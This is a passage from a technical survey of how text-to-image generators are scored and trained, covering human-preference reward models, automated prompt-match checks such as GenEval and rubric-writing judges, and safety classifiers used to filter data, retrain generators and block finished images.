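where each a is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The weights w come from 44,000 preference pairs and the same Bradley–Terry loss as before. If two images get the same answers except on one question with a weight of 0.5, the model predicts that 62% of people will choose the image with the yes. A developer can see which answer made the difference. On HPDv2 this costs a little accuracy, 81.7% against HPSv2's 83.3%. On the developers' own set of 500 image pairs VisionReward came out ahead, with 59.5% against PickScore's 57.6%, but a lead that small could be chance.

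DiT-Reward uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, as its backbone. Yang and colleagues reasoned that a network able to draw a convincing hand must contain information about what a convincing hand looks like. To score an image, they compress it into the form the generator works with, add 0.5% noise because the generator was trained only on noisy images, and run it through the network together with the prompt. They then take the network's internal values at four of its 38 layers, rather than its usual output, a direction for removing noise. They average each layer's values over the whole image and feed the results to a small network that computes the score.

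With the generator frozen and only the small network trained, this reached 72.3% accuracy on HPDv3, well above PickScore and HPSv2, so the information was already in the generator. It was most useful in the middle and later layers. A score read from the first layer alone was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the twenty-fifth layer. Training the whole network raised accuracy to 77.6%, slightly better than HPSv3 with the same data.

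If the generator being trained uses the same compressed form, the reward model can score its output without first converting it to pixels. Scoring this way takes 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a frozen generator, FLUX.1-dev, to score images that are still mostly noise. Its method predicted human choices 70% of the time on average across four test sets.

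Yang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with each of the two reward models and had GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the resulting images from 1 to 10. The version trained with DiT-Reward got higher overall grades throughout, by an average of 0.23 points from GPT-5 and 0.41 from Gemini. It scored slightly lower on matching the prompt, which suggests that a generator's features carry more information about how an image looks than about how well it matches the prompt.

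### How far disagreement limits accuracy

On ImageRewardDB, accuracy has risen only from 65.1% to 67.0% since 2023. Raters disagree so often on this dataset that a perfect model might not do much better. If a share q of people, more than half, prefers image A, a model does best by picking A, which matches a randomly chosen rater with probability q. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)².

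Two raters agreed about two times in three on ImageRewardDB, so a perfect model would be right between about 65% and 78% of the time, depending on how opinion divides on each pair. The figure would be 78% if every pair divided people 78 to 22, and about 65% if 31% of the pairs were unanimous and the rest split people evenly. The limit may be a little higher in practice, because Xu and colleagues took their test pairs from raters who agreed more closely with the researchers. Today's models could be almost at the limit or up to eleven points below it, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

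A reward model can still predict people's preferences better than a person can, because it learns from many raters whose individual quirks cancel out. On HPDv2, a single rater agreed with the raters' average ranking 85.0% of the time. HPSv2 scored slightly lower, and HPSv3 and DiT-Reward have scored slightly higher. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it predicted users' choices correctly 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for other people, though the users themselves would presumably do better.

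Disagreement among raters matters less when many people judge each pair of images, as they did for most of HPDv3. HPSv3++ predicts 86.7% of the preferences in HPDv3 correctly, so HPSv3's lower accuracy of 76.9% must have had some cause other than disagreement among raters.

### Rich detail, counting and position

Some errors are systematic, and more votes of the same kind may not remove them. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, found that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give lower scores to richly detailed images. Someone who types "a castle" may be delighted by ivy, banners and evening light, but none of these is in the prompt. Ba and colleagues describe CLIP's score roughly as

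shared information / √(information in the prompt × information in the image)

If the prompt holds 4 units of information and the image shows all of them plus 5 more, the score is 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. With 12 extra units, the score drops to 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.50, although the image still shows everything in the prompt. This hardly matters for a weak generator, because its images gain most by showing more of what the prompt asks for. Once they show all of it, any further detail lowers the score. The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, since nobody measures these quantities directly.

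The size of the effect varies a lot between metrics. Ba and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo from plain prompts and from versions enriched by a language model. With the enriched prompts, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914, but the average PickScore barely changed, from 22.03 to 22.01. Their complaint therefore applies more to CLIP than to the models trained on many human choices.

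Their remedy is to train two scorers and multiply their scores. They enriched 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, generated an image for each, and grouped it with the image a user had preferred and the one the user had rejected. The first scorer, ICT ("image-contained-text"), measures how much of the prompt an image shows. Its training target rises with the CLIP score up to a threshold and then stays at 1, so extra detail isn't penalized. The target for the new images is always 1. The second scorer, HP ("high preference"), doesn't receive the prompt and learns only to rank the three images by quality.

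This combination predicted 88.8% of the rankings in Ba and colleagues' test, against 79.0% for PickScore. But its whole advantage comes from pairs with an enriched image, which they had ranked first by definition. On choices that users had made, PickScore predicted 74.8% and the combination 66.4%. The combined scorer may do little more than recognise the look of the enriched images. Human ratings provide better evidence in its favour. Ten raters compared images for 300 prompts, and 71% of the time they preferred the generator trained with the combined score to one trained with PickScore.

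Reward models are also bad at checking simple facts about an image. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) tested them by pairing an image with two captions, one correct and one containing an error such as a wrong position or number. On a test of where objects are, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all scored between 50% and 52%, where chance is 50%. HPSv3 scored 86%, but Qwen2.5-VL, an ordinary VLM with no preference training, scored 97% when asked whether this was a good image of the caption. Averaged over all the paper's visual tests, HPSv3 scored 12.9 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL.

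Su and colleagues conclude that preference training weakens a VLM's existing abilities. Their comparison with HPSv3 doesn't quite prove this, because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as the model HPSv3 was trained from, while HPSv3's developers report starting from the older Qwen2-VL. But when Su and colleagues trained another VLM on ImageRewardDB themselves, it lost abilities in the same way, even when they changed only a few of its weights.

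The cause may be that two images paired for the same prompt usually differ in beauty as well as in accuracy, so a model can predict most choices from beauty alone. The score can be written as r(x, c) = a(x) + m(x, c), where a is the general appeal of image x and m is how well it fits prompt c. An ordinary pair trains both terms at once. If a pair instead consists of one image with two different prompts, a(x) cancels out of the difference between the scores, and the loss can fall only if m improves.

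Su and colleagues made about 37,000 such pairs from existing datasets, for instance by changing a correct count by one, and added them to ImageRewardDB. The resulting model predicted 66.3% of human choices, about as many as HPSv3, and did much better on the visual tests than the other models trained on preferences. The researchers used the model to pick the best of 50 images for prompts that specify objects, numbers, colours and positions. With the small generator SD-Turbo, 64.5% of the chosen images were correct, compared with 62.4% for the next best reward model.

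### Why a reward model weakens as the generator improves

A reward model learns from people's choices between the images available at the time. Better generators produce images unlike any in that training data, and the differences between the new images are often finer than those in the training pairs. Reinforcement learning makes the images harder still to compare, because those for one prompt become more alike while the reward model stays the same.

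*HPSv3++* (2026) tracks this through the standard deviation of scores among images for the same prompt. Over a run of reinforcement learning, HPSv3's standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.82. For two images one standard deviation apart, the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scoring image therefore fell from 74% to 69%. The generator learns from differences in score, so as they shrink, random errors in the scores make up more of what it learns.

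HPSv3++ is meant to fix this with newer data and a model that adapts to the stage of training. Its developers used Qwen-Image, a recent generator, to make six images for each of 185,000 prompts. Raters picked the best and worst of each six, once for matching the prompt and once for looks. Filtering left 212,000 pairs. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, as they do in reinforcement learning. To keep the model from forgetting HPSv3's older data, the developers compared each update with the one the older pairs would produce and removed any part that pointed the opposite way.

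In a second stage, the model also received an estimate of the generator's capability and how far reinforcement learning had progressed. It trained partly on images without human labels, using a loss that falls as the scores of images for the same prompt spread out. The spread of HPSv3++'s scores then grew from 1.23 to 2.67 during reinforcement learning.

The developers trained the model to produce that growth, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. When they kept the images fixed and changed only the input for training progress, the spread still rose, from 0.99 to 1.21 for Qwen-Image and from 1.24 to 1.60 for the older generator SDXL. At a spread of 2.67, the model also predicts a 94% preference for the higher-scoring of two images one standard deviation apart, which is very confident for images that are becoming more alike.

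Part of HPSv3++'s gain in accuracy on HPDv3 may come from recognising which generator made an image. Its accuracy was 76.5% after the first stage, no better than HPSv3's, and rose to 86.7% after the second, which included ranking images from different generators against each other. Many HPDv3 pairs also compare images from different generators. On ImageRewardDB, HPSv3++ is slightly worse than HPSv3.

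The developers also trained one version of Qwen-Image with each reward model. Over 100 prompts, 12 raters chose the image from the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. The test doesn't separate the effect of the newer data from that of the wider spread. Fresh human choices are an obvious remedy in any case, and public leaderboards collect them continuously. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its Arena reward model on about 5 million votes, cast up to June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators.

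## Automated checks of whether an image matches its prompt

Reward models also check facts poorly on images from newer generators. Using 307,772 images from four of these generators, *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) compared how the reward model PickScore and the benchmark GenEval 2 rank pairs of images made from the same prompt. GenEval 2 checks objects, counts, attributes and positions one by one. The two rankings agreed on 52.5% to 56.7% of pairs, depending on the generator, while chance agreement would be 50%. A developer who wants images to match these details of a prompt therefore needs a separate check. The options range from programs that count objects to models that choose their own criteria, and the prompt "two red cups left of a blue book" is enough to compare most of them.

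### Object detectors and text readers

An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives it a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, built a benchmark of 553 short prompts around one. Their prompts mostly test count, colour and position separately, but the same steps work for the cups:

1. Run the detector and keep the boxes labelled "cup" or "book".
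2. Count the cups, using only boxes with a confidence above 0.9, because the detector otherwise reports too many.
3. Cut out each object, replace its background with grey, and have CLIP pick the best-fitting colour from a fixed list.
4. Compare the centres of the boxes. A cup is left of the book only if the gap exceeds a minimum that grows with the size of the boxes.
5. Pass the image if every check succeeds, and fail it otherwise.

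On 1,200 images, this procedure agreed with human raters 83% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 88% of the time. Background visible through a hole in an object, such as the gap inside a cup's handle, can cause errors in the colour check. The detector can also merge overlapping cups into one box, and it is less accurate on clip art than on photographs.

GenEval has become less accurate as generators have improved. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 human judgments on images from eight generators. GenEval marked 44.8% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, as correct, and people marked 42.5%. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the figures were 75.4% and 93.1%. In one case the detector mistook a dining table for a bench. Its training photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them.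 Errors this large can reverse a ranking. GenEval scores Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, but people rated Gemini slightly higher.

When a prompt asks for specific words, optical character recognition software can transcribe the text in the image, and a program can compare it with the request. A common score is 1 − d/n, where n is the number of characters requested and d is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the text. If the prompt asks for a sign with "OPEN LATE" and the sign reads "OPEN LATTE", the score is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, which is high for a sign with a different meaning. The score also ignores where the text appears, so the words could be on the pavement instead of the sign.

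General models used to be a poor substitute for text readers. In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked three models questions about rendered text, and the answers matched those of human raters only 14% to 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One model, PaLI, answered "yes" almost every time the image contained any text.

### One question about the whole image

Detectors recognize only a fixed list of objects, so they can't check most real prompts. VQAScore instead puts the whole prompt into one question for a VLM: "Does this image show two red cups left of a blue book? Answer in one word, Yes or No." The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", so an image with a probability of 0.95 ranks above one with 0.60, even though the model would answer "Yes" to both.

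Kamath and colleagues measured how often VQAScore gives a randomly chosen correct image a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It did so 92.4% of the time with Qwen3-VL as the VLM and 91.2% with GPT-4o. But VQAScore gets worse with time, as each of the three generations of Qwen's VLM they tried was less accurate on images from generators released after it. A low score also doesn't show whether the problem is the cups, the book or the position.

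GenEval 2 therefore comes with a different score, Soft-TIFA, which uses a separate question for each requirement. The cup prompt has six: "two", "red", "cups", "left of", "blue" and "book". Suppose the VLM gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 for five of them and 0.05 for "blue". The ordinary average, 0.80, describes how much of the prompt the image gets right. The geometric mean, the sixth root of the product, is 0.58. It drops more when a single requirement fails, which is enough to make the image wrong.

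The geometric mean ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell less on newer generators. However, it overestimates how many images are correct. It scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at 44.6%, while people found that only 31.0% of the model's images met every requirement. This is probably partly because the geometric mean takes a root; the plain product in the example would be 0.04.

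GenEval 2 is also much harder than its predecessor, with 800 prompts of three to ten requirements each. Human raters judged that the best model met 85% of individual requirements but met every requirement in only 36% of prompts. If errors were independent, a model that met 85% of requirements would fully satisfy about 38% of prompts, so long prompts seem to fail mainly because they give the model more chances to make a mistake.

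### Checklists of dependent questions

GenEval 2 fills in templates, so a program can write its questions, but a language model has to write the questions for prompts that people type. *TIFA* (2023) popularised this approach with 25,000 questions for about 4,000 prompts. Cho and colleagues found two weaknesses in it. First, some questions repeat each other ("Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?"), so the score counts one detail twice. In a sample of 30 prompts, only 65% of TIFA's questions were unique. Second, a VLM can contradict itself, answering that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue.

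Their method has the language model break the prompt into objects, attributes, relations and properties of the whole image. The language model then turns each item into a yes/no question and notes which questions depend on others. In the same sample, 97.5% of the questions were unique. For the cups, the list could look like this, with answers for an image that has a green book and for one that has a blue box instead of a book:

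| Question | Depends on | Green book | Blue box, no dependencies | Blue box, with dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there cups? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Are there exactly two cups? | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Are the cups red? | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is there a book? | – | Yes | No | No |
| 5. Is the book blue? | 4 | No | Yes | Not asked |
| 6. Are the cups left of the book? | 1, 4 | Yes | Yes | Not asked |
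| Score | | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/6 |

Without dependencies, the blue box earns two points as if it were the book, so the image ties with one that only has a wrong colour. With dependencies, a "no" to question 4 means that questions 5 and 6 go unasked and score zero, so the image loses three points for the missing book. Leaving the unasked questions out of the total would instead give 3/4 and count the missing book as a single failure.

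Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) count unasked questions as failures in *Arena-T2I Hard*. They tested this choice by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a checklist reward together with PickScore. In pairwise comparisons by a VLM judge, the version trained without dependencies won 45.8% of the time against the one trained with them.

Ban and colleagues also compared the models' answers with a person's answers to 1,810 questions about 100 images. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the person 93.0% of the time. The smaller Qwen3.5-27B agreed 91.9% of the time, and the researchers used it for training because it is easier to run. At that rate, a list of 18 questions has one or two wrong answers on average. These errors have little effect on an average over many images, but they can easily determine which of two images scores higher when the two differ in one detail.

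Ban and colleagues' benchmark has 310 prompts from a public voting site, with about 30 questions each. The best of 11 generators, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, met 85.5% of the requirements. Recraft V4 came fourth and HunyuanImage 3.0 tenth, although the public vote ranked Recraft 29th and HunyuanImage 15th. The researchers conclude that voters sometimes put beauty above accuracy. Part of the difference could also come from the prompts, which average about 430 words, much longer than what visitors to the site normally type. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead of Gemini, every generator's score fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but none moved more than one place in the ranking.

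### Judges that write a critique or a rubric

If one of the cups has two handles on the same side, the image still passes all six questions, because the prompt doesn't mention handles. *Think Before You Score* deals with such faults by having the judge choose its criteria from the image as well as the prompt before scoring, so the criteria can cover visible defects.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, trained a judge to write a critique before scoring. Human critiques would be expensive to collect, so they produced them from ordinary preference pairs:

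1. A VLM with 32 billion parameters receives the prompt, both images and the person's choice. It writes a justification, with scores from 1 to 4 for prompt match, visual quality and rendered text.
2. The same VLM receives the justification without the person's choice and has to work out which image the person preferred. The researchers discard the justification if it gets this wrong, and about 72% survive.
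3. A model with 8 billion parameters learns to write the surviving justifications without access to the choice.

The large VLM also graded each image on its own, so that the small model could learn to score single images.

On MMRB2, a test with 1,000 pairs of generated images, the trained judge picked the image people preferred 64.2% of the time. The small model it was trained from had scored 59.4%, and the large VLM scored 64.1%. Another copy of the small model learned from the large one without human choices and scored only 57.4%, so the improvement depended on the human choices.

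Wang and colleagues then used the judge as a reward to train FLUX.1-dev, which raised the generator's score on a prompt-following benchmark from 61.0 to 70.3. With the large VLM as the judge, the score rose to 66.5, and with a conventional reward that gives only a number, it fell slightly to 60.1. They attribute the large VLM's smaller gain to instability, because an untrained judge can give markedly different scores to images of similar quality. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gained about ten points overall with the new judge, but its score for rendered text fell from 15.2 to 10.1.

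These comparisons don't isolate the effect of writing a critique, since the judges also differ in size and training data. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled test. Its judge first writes a rubric for the prompt, with a few criteria, a weight for each, and a description of what each score from 0 to 4 means. It then scores both images on every criterion and adds up each image's weighted scores.

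For the cups, the weights might be 0.4 for the objects and their number, 0.3 for colours, 0.2 for position and 0.1 for image quality. Suppose the image with the green book scores 4, 2, 4 and 3 on these criteria, and an image with the right colours but three cups scores 2, 4, 4 and 4. The totals are 3.3 and 3.2, so the image with the green book ranks higher. If the first two weights are swapped, the totals become 3.1 and 3.4, and the image with three cups ranks higher. The swap changes each of those weights by 0.1, which is about the average difference Kan and colleagues found between the weights of matching criteria when their judge wrote five rubrics for the same prompt.

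Training on rubrics still worked better than training on the bare choices from the same pairs. On MMRB2, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 70.1% with rubrics and 65.1% without, and the 9-billion-parameter model scored 70.3% and 66.4%. Training on the bare choices didn't improve the larger model's score, which was 66.9% before training. Some of the advantage may come from the stronger model that generated the rubrics, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the small models learned from its scores as well as from the rubric format. A further round of reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score to 72.0%.

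### Judges that call vision tools

A model's critique of an image doesn't help if the model misjudges where things are. *Getting Space Right* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs of images in which only one had the spatial arrangement in the prompt. The model chose correctly for 48.1% of the pairs about left, right, above and below, which is no better than chance. It reached 58.3% on depth and 67.7% on whether one object hides part of another.

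Their judge, SpatialCritic, gives the same model access to specialised vision tools. For "a palm tree is closer to the camera than a blue beach umbrella", the model splits the prompt into claims about the tree, the umbrella, the colour and the distance, and marks the uncertain ones. One tool then outlines the two objects, and another estimates how far each point in the image is from the camera. The model compares the two objects' distances to judge the image. It follows a fixed routine like this one for common relations and puts together its own sequence of tools for unusual prompts.

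Tan and colleagues also trained the model to use the tools, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and −1.5 for an invalid one. Correct answers that were too long earned slightly less.

| Judge | Left, right, above, below | Depth | Hidden parts | All 13 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.1% | 58.3% | 67.7% | 84.9% |
| The same model with tools | 79.7% | 88.0% | 81.5% | 92.9% |
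| With tools and training | 81.0% | 90.7% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, without these tools | 97.5% | 91.7% | 87.7% | 96.7% |

The overall figures understate the effect on spatial relations, because easier categories, such as whether an object is present, contain far more pairs. But the researchers built the test the same way as the training data, which favours their judge. Gemini 3.8 Flash is slightly better without the tools, so the tools may mostly make up for a small model's weaknesses.

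Tan and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with different rewards but the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the model's average across seven prompt-following scores was 78.4. Training with GenEval's detector as the reward lowered the average to 51.9. Using GenEval 2's questions raised it to 81.2, and using SpatialCritic raised it to 81.9, so the tools added little here. With a different algorithm, using GenEval 2's questions as the reward raised the average to 82.3.

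### How often judges agree with people

Agreement is much lower for overall preferences than for single yes/no questions. Kan and colleagues compared judges on MMRB2 and on GenAI-Bench, an older test from 2024. They also had three experts relabel GenAI-Bench and kept the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label.

| Judge | MMRB2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, undisputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
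| PickScore | 57.6% | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | 70.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 74.1% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 73.9% | 84.8% |

Every judge does about ten points better on the undisputed pairs, which means that many of the apparent errors are on pairs where people disagree or the label is wrong. PickScore scores higher than GPT-5.4 on the older test but clearly lower on the newer one, which fits the pattern of reward models getting worse as the images change.

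Neither GenAI-Bench column shows how the judges handle ties, because Kan and colleagues removed pairs that people had called equally good or equally bad. Ties are common in training. Six yes/no questions allow only seven different scores, and if every image for a prompt gets 5/6, the generator can't learn from the total, even though one image may have the wrong colour and another the wrong position. Yu and Lu keep these differences by comparing the images separately on each requirement. Using the VLM's probabilities instead of yes/no answers also breaks many ties, though some of the resulting differences will be noise.

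Ban and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the images the second time, to cancel out any effect of order on their judge's verdicts. They then collected 1,899 human votes comparing their trained generator with six others. The human votes and the judge's verdicts produced the same overall winner in all six cases, although this is a much easier standard to meet than agreement on each pair of images.

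A judge's mistakes are harder to notice when the same model, or a closely related one, both provides the training reward and grades the result. Tan and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to grade generators trained with smaller Qwen3-VL judges, and the larger and smaller models may make the same mistakes. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) guards against this by also giving GenEval 2's questions to a judge from a different family, InternVL3.5-38B, and reporting both scores.

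## Safety classifiers that reject images

Safety classifiers are models that decide whether a prompt or image breaks a content policy. Developers use them to catch images they don't want to produce, including ones that match the prompt perfectly. OpenAI offers a typical one for free. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes or no for each category of harm, along with an overall yes or no. A score above a chosen threshold becomes a yes. A low threshold catches more harmful images but also rejects more harmless ones, and no threshold suits everyone because people disagree about what is harmful.

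A developer can use a classifier to remove images from the training data, to provide a training signal for the generator, or to block finished images. The first two uses change what the generator learns, but blocking alone does not.

### Removing images from the training data

Before training DALL·E 2, released in 2022, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from hundreds of millions of captioned internet images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company started with a few hundred examples for each category, then had people label the images its classifiers were most likely to get wrong. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the violent and sexual images, because teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images were neither violent nor sexual.

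To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy made fewer explicit images. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy generated more men than women, and the filtered copy generated almost only men. A likely reason is that filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

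OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight. Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and the filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs. Two-thirds of what remains are cats, and counting each dog twice in the training loss restores the balance. Real images don't come sorted into groups like this, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one. The weight of an image is

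w = P(full | image) / P(filtered | image)

In the example, dogs make up 1/2 of the full dataset and 1/3 of the filtered one, so a dog picture has a 60% chance of coming from the full dataset. Its weight is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A cat picture's weight is 0.43/0.57, or 0.75, so each dog picture counts twice as much as each cat picture.

Reweighting works only if the classifier that sets the weights is fairly crude. Every image that survives the filter is in both the filtered and unfiltered datasets, so a classifier that had learned exactly which images the filter removes would give all the survivors the same weight and leave the bias uncorrected. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier that could detect only broad categories. With the weights, "man" and "woman" both came within 1% of their original frequency, and a generator fine-tuned using the weights behaved much more like the one trained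 on unfiltered data on the prompts that had revealed the bias.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its general filters for sexual and violent images and combined them with narrower filters for subcategories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). This left more training data and reduced the bias against women.

### Training the generator away from harmful images

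Once a generator has learned to make harmful images, developers can use judgments of its output to train it out of the habit. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, argue that naming the unwanted content in words works badly, because a word like "nudity" doesn't tell the model whether a classical painting is acceptable. Their method lets people show what they mean:

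1. Generate images with the original model from simple prompts that contain the unwanted concept.
2. Have people label the images. For nudity they answer yes or no. For concepts without a clear boundary, such as bleeding or an artist's style, they rank several images by how strongly each one shows it.
3. Train a small network on top of CLIP to predict these answers, with a squared error for yes/no labels and the Bradley–Terry loss for rankings. The network's output is a harm score.
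4. Take the 50 images with the highest scores and search for an artificial word v that makes the generator produce images like them. The "word" is a list of numbers that the generator processes like any other word in a prompt.
5. Fine-tune the generator until v has no effect.

For the last step, let x be a partly noisy image, ε(x; v) the noise the generator predicts when the prompt is v, and ε(x) the noise it predicts with an empty prompt. The loss is the squared difference

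‖ε(x; v) − ε(x)‖²

and training treats ε(x) as a fixed target. The images x come from a slowly updated copy of the generator that receives v as its prompt, so training concentrates on whatever harmful content is left.

Kim and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with prompts that often led to nudity. An automated detector classed 74.18% of the original model's images as unsafe. Fine-tuning against the plain word "nudity" reduced this to 2.78%, and fine-tuning against the learned word reduced it to 0.28%. A word learned from generated images without human labels left about 2%, so the labels account for most of that last improvement. Five people collected the labels in less than three hours. For bleeding, the share of inappropriate images fell less, from 66% to 31% with the plain word and 23% with the learned one.

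The learned word also had fewer side effects. When the researchers removed Vincent van Gogh's style using his name, a quarter of the images meant to be paintings looked like photographs. With the learned word, only 5% did, and fewer images were still recognisable as his style. The labels are a weak point, though, because even for nudity, with written guidelines, agreement between the raters was only 0.50 out of 1 after correcting for chance.

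Several later methods don't need people to label images. *AlignGuard* (2024) has a language model write matching safe and unsafe prompts, then trains the generator to prefer the safe image of each pair. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning, which requires only prompts and a reward. An ordinary reward for matching the prompt would encourage unsafe images when the prompt is unsafe, so they adjust those prompts first. They subtract the average CLIP-style embedding of some unsafe descriptions from the average for safe ones to get a direction that represents safety. If a prompt's embedding lies on the unsafe side, they move it along this direction and reward images that match the result.

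In a simplified example, two numbers describe each prompt and image, the first for subject and the second for safety. An unsafe prompt is (0.8, −0.6), an image that shows exactly what it asks for has the same numbers, and a harmless image of the same subject is (1, 0). Multiplying the prompt and image entry by entry and adding the results gives a reward of 1 for the unsafe image and 0.8 for the harmless one. Adding 0.5 to the prompt's second number, as Kumar and colleagues do, and rescaling to the original length changes the prompt to (0.99, −0.12). The rewards become 0.87 for the unsafe image and 0.99 for the harmless one.

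After this training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made inappropriate images for 18.1% of a set of risky prompts, down from 48.9%. Violent images also became much rarer, although most of the unsafe training prompts were about nudity. A detector found 31 exposed body parts, down from 646, but more than half of the original 646 were feet, bellies and armpits. Another variant reduced the count to 15 but made inappropriate images 33.4% of the time. The paper's abstract quotes the 15 and the 18.1% together, although no single version achieved both.

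The design of the reward had a large effect on image quality. When the researchers simply penalised images for matching unsafe prompts, nudity almost disappeared but quality fell sharply. They measured quality with FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. A lower FID means a closer match. FID rose from 91 to 167 with the penalty, but only to 99 with the shifted prompts.

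*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a related approach, monitoring the image while it forms and redirecting unsafe prompts towards safe images.

Safety methods can also damage a model in ways that FID doesn't detect. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) retested several safety methods on harmless prompts, using TIFA's questions about objects, counts and relations. One method, DES, had a better FID than the base model (16.2 against 17.2) and nearly the same CLIP score, but its TIFA score was 6.2% lower overall and 13% lower on prompts about food.

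DES and similar methods retrain the part of the model that turns the prompt into numbers, so that unsafe prompts end up close to safe ones. Yousaf and colleagues found that harmless prompts also moved closer together, which would make "two dogs" and "three dogs" harder for the generator to distinguish. They measured spread as the prompts' average squared distance from their mean. The base model scored 76.3 on TIFA. DES kept 80% of the original spread and scored 71.6, while another method, Adv-Unlearn, kept 72% and scored 63.1.

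The researchers' remedy supports the idea that the lost spread causes the errors, which the correlation alone doesn't prove. They added two terms to DES's loss, one that penalises any reduction in spread and one that keeps neighbouring prompts in similar relation to each other. The TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and still only 1.2% of attempts to make the generator produce unsafe images succeeded, compared with 67.6% for the base model.

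### Blocking finished images

A service can also check each image before the user sees it, without changing the generator. OpenAI's classifier for sexual images in DALL·E 3 was a small network on top of CLIP. OpenAI first labelled the classifier's training images by whether the prompt was unsafe, but unsafe prompts often produced harmless images, so many labels were wrong. It used another company's image classifier to help correct them. Because the sexual part of an image can be small, OpenAI also pasted sexual images into harmless ones so that they covered a fifth of the area. It pasted harmless images into other harmless ones so that the classifier wouldn't just learn to detect pasted rectangles.

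These changes and better training settings cut the share of harmless test images the classifier flagged from 22.3% to 10.4%, while it still caught 88% of the sexual ones. On 64 especially hard images, the share it caught rose from 1.6% to 64.1%, and to 78.1% when it looked at three sections of each image instead of only the centre.

When this classifier flagged an image, DALL·E 3 also ran the prompt again and used the classifier during the denoising steps to steer the new image away from sexual content. This changes the image without updating the generator's weights.

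OpenAI's current system has more layers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), a language model first checks the request against the policy. A safety model that can reason about text and images then checks everything that goes into the generator, including any uploaded pictures, and later the finished image. Any of these checks can stop the request.

OpenAI tested the whole system on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With Sunburst, the more capable of the two Images 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% to a block and 1.09% to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe image, the system stopped 21.9/(21.9 + 1.09), or about 95%, of unsafe attempts. The same calculation gives very different results for different kinds of content:

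| Content | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |

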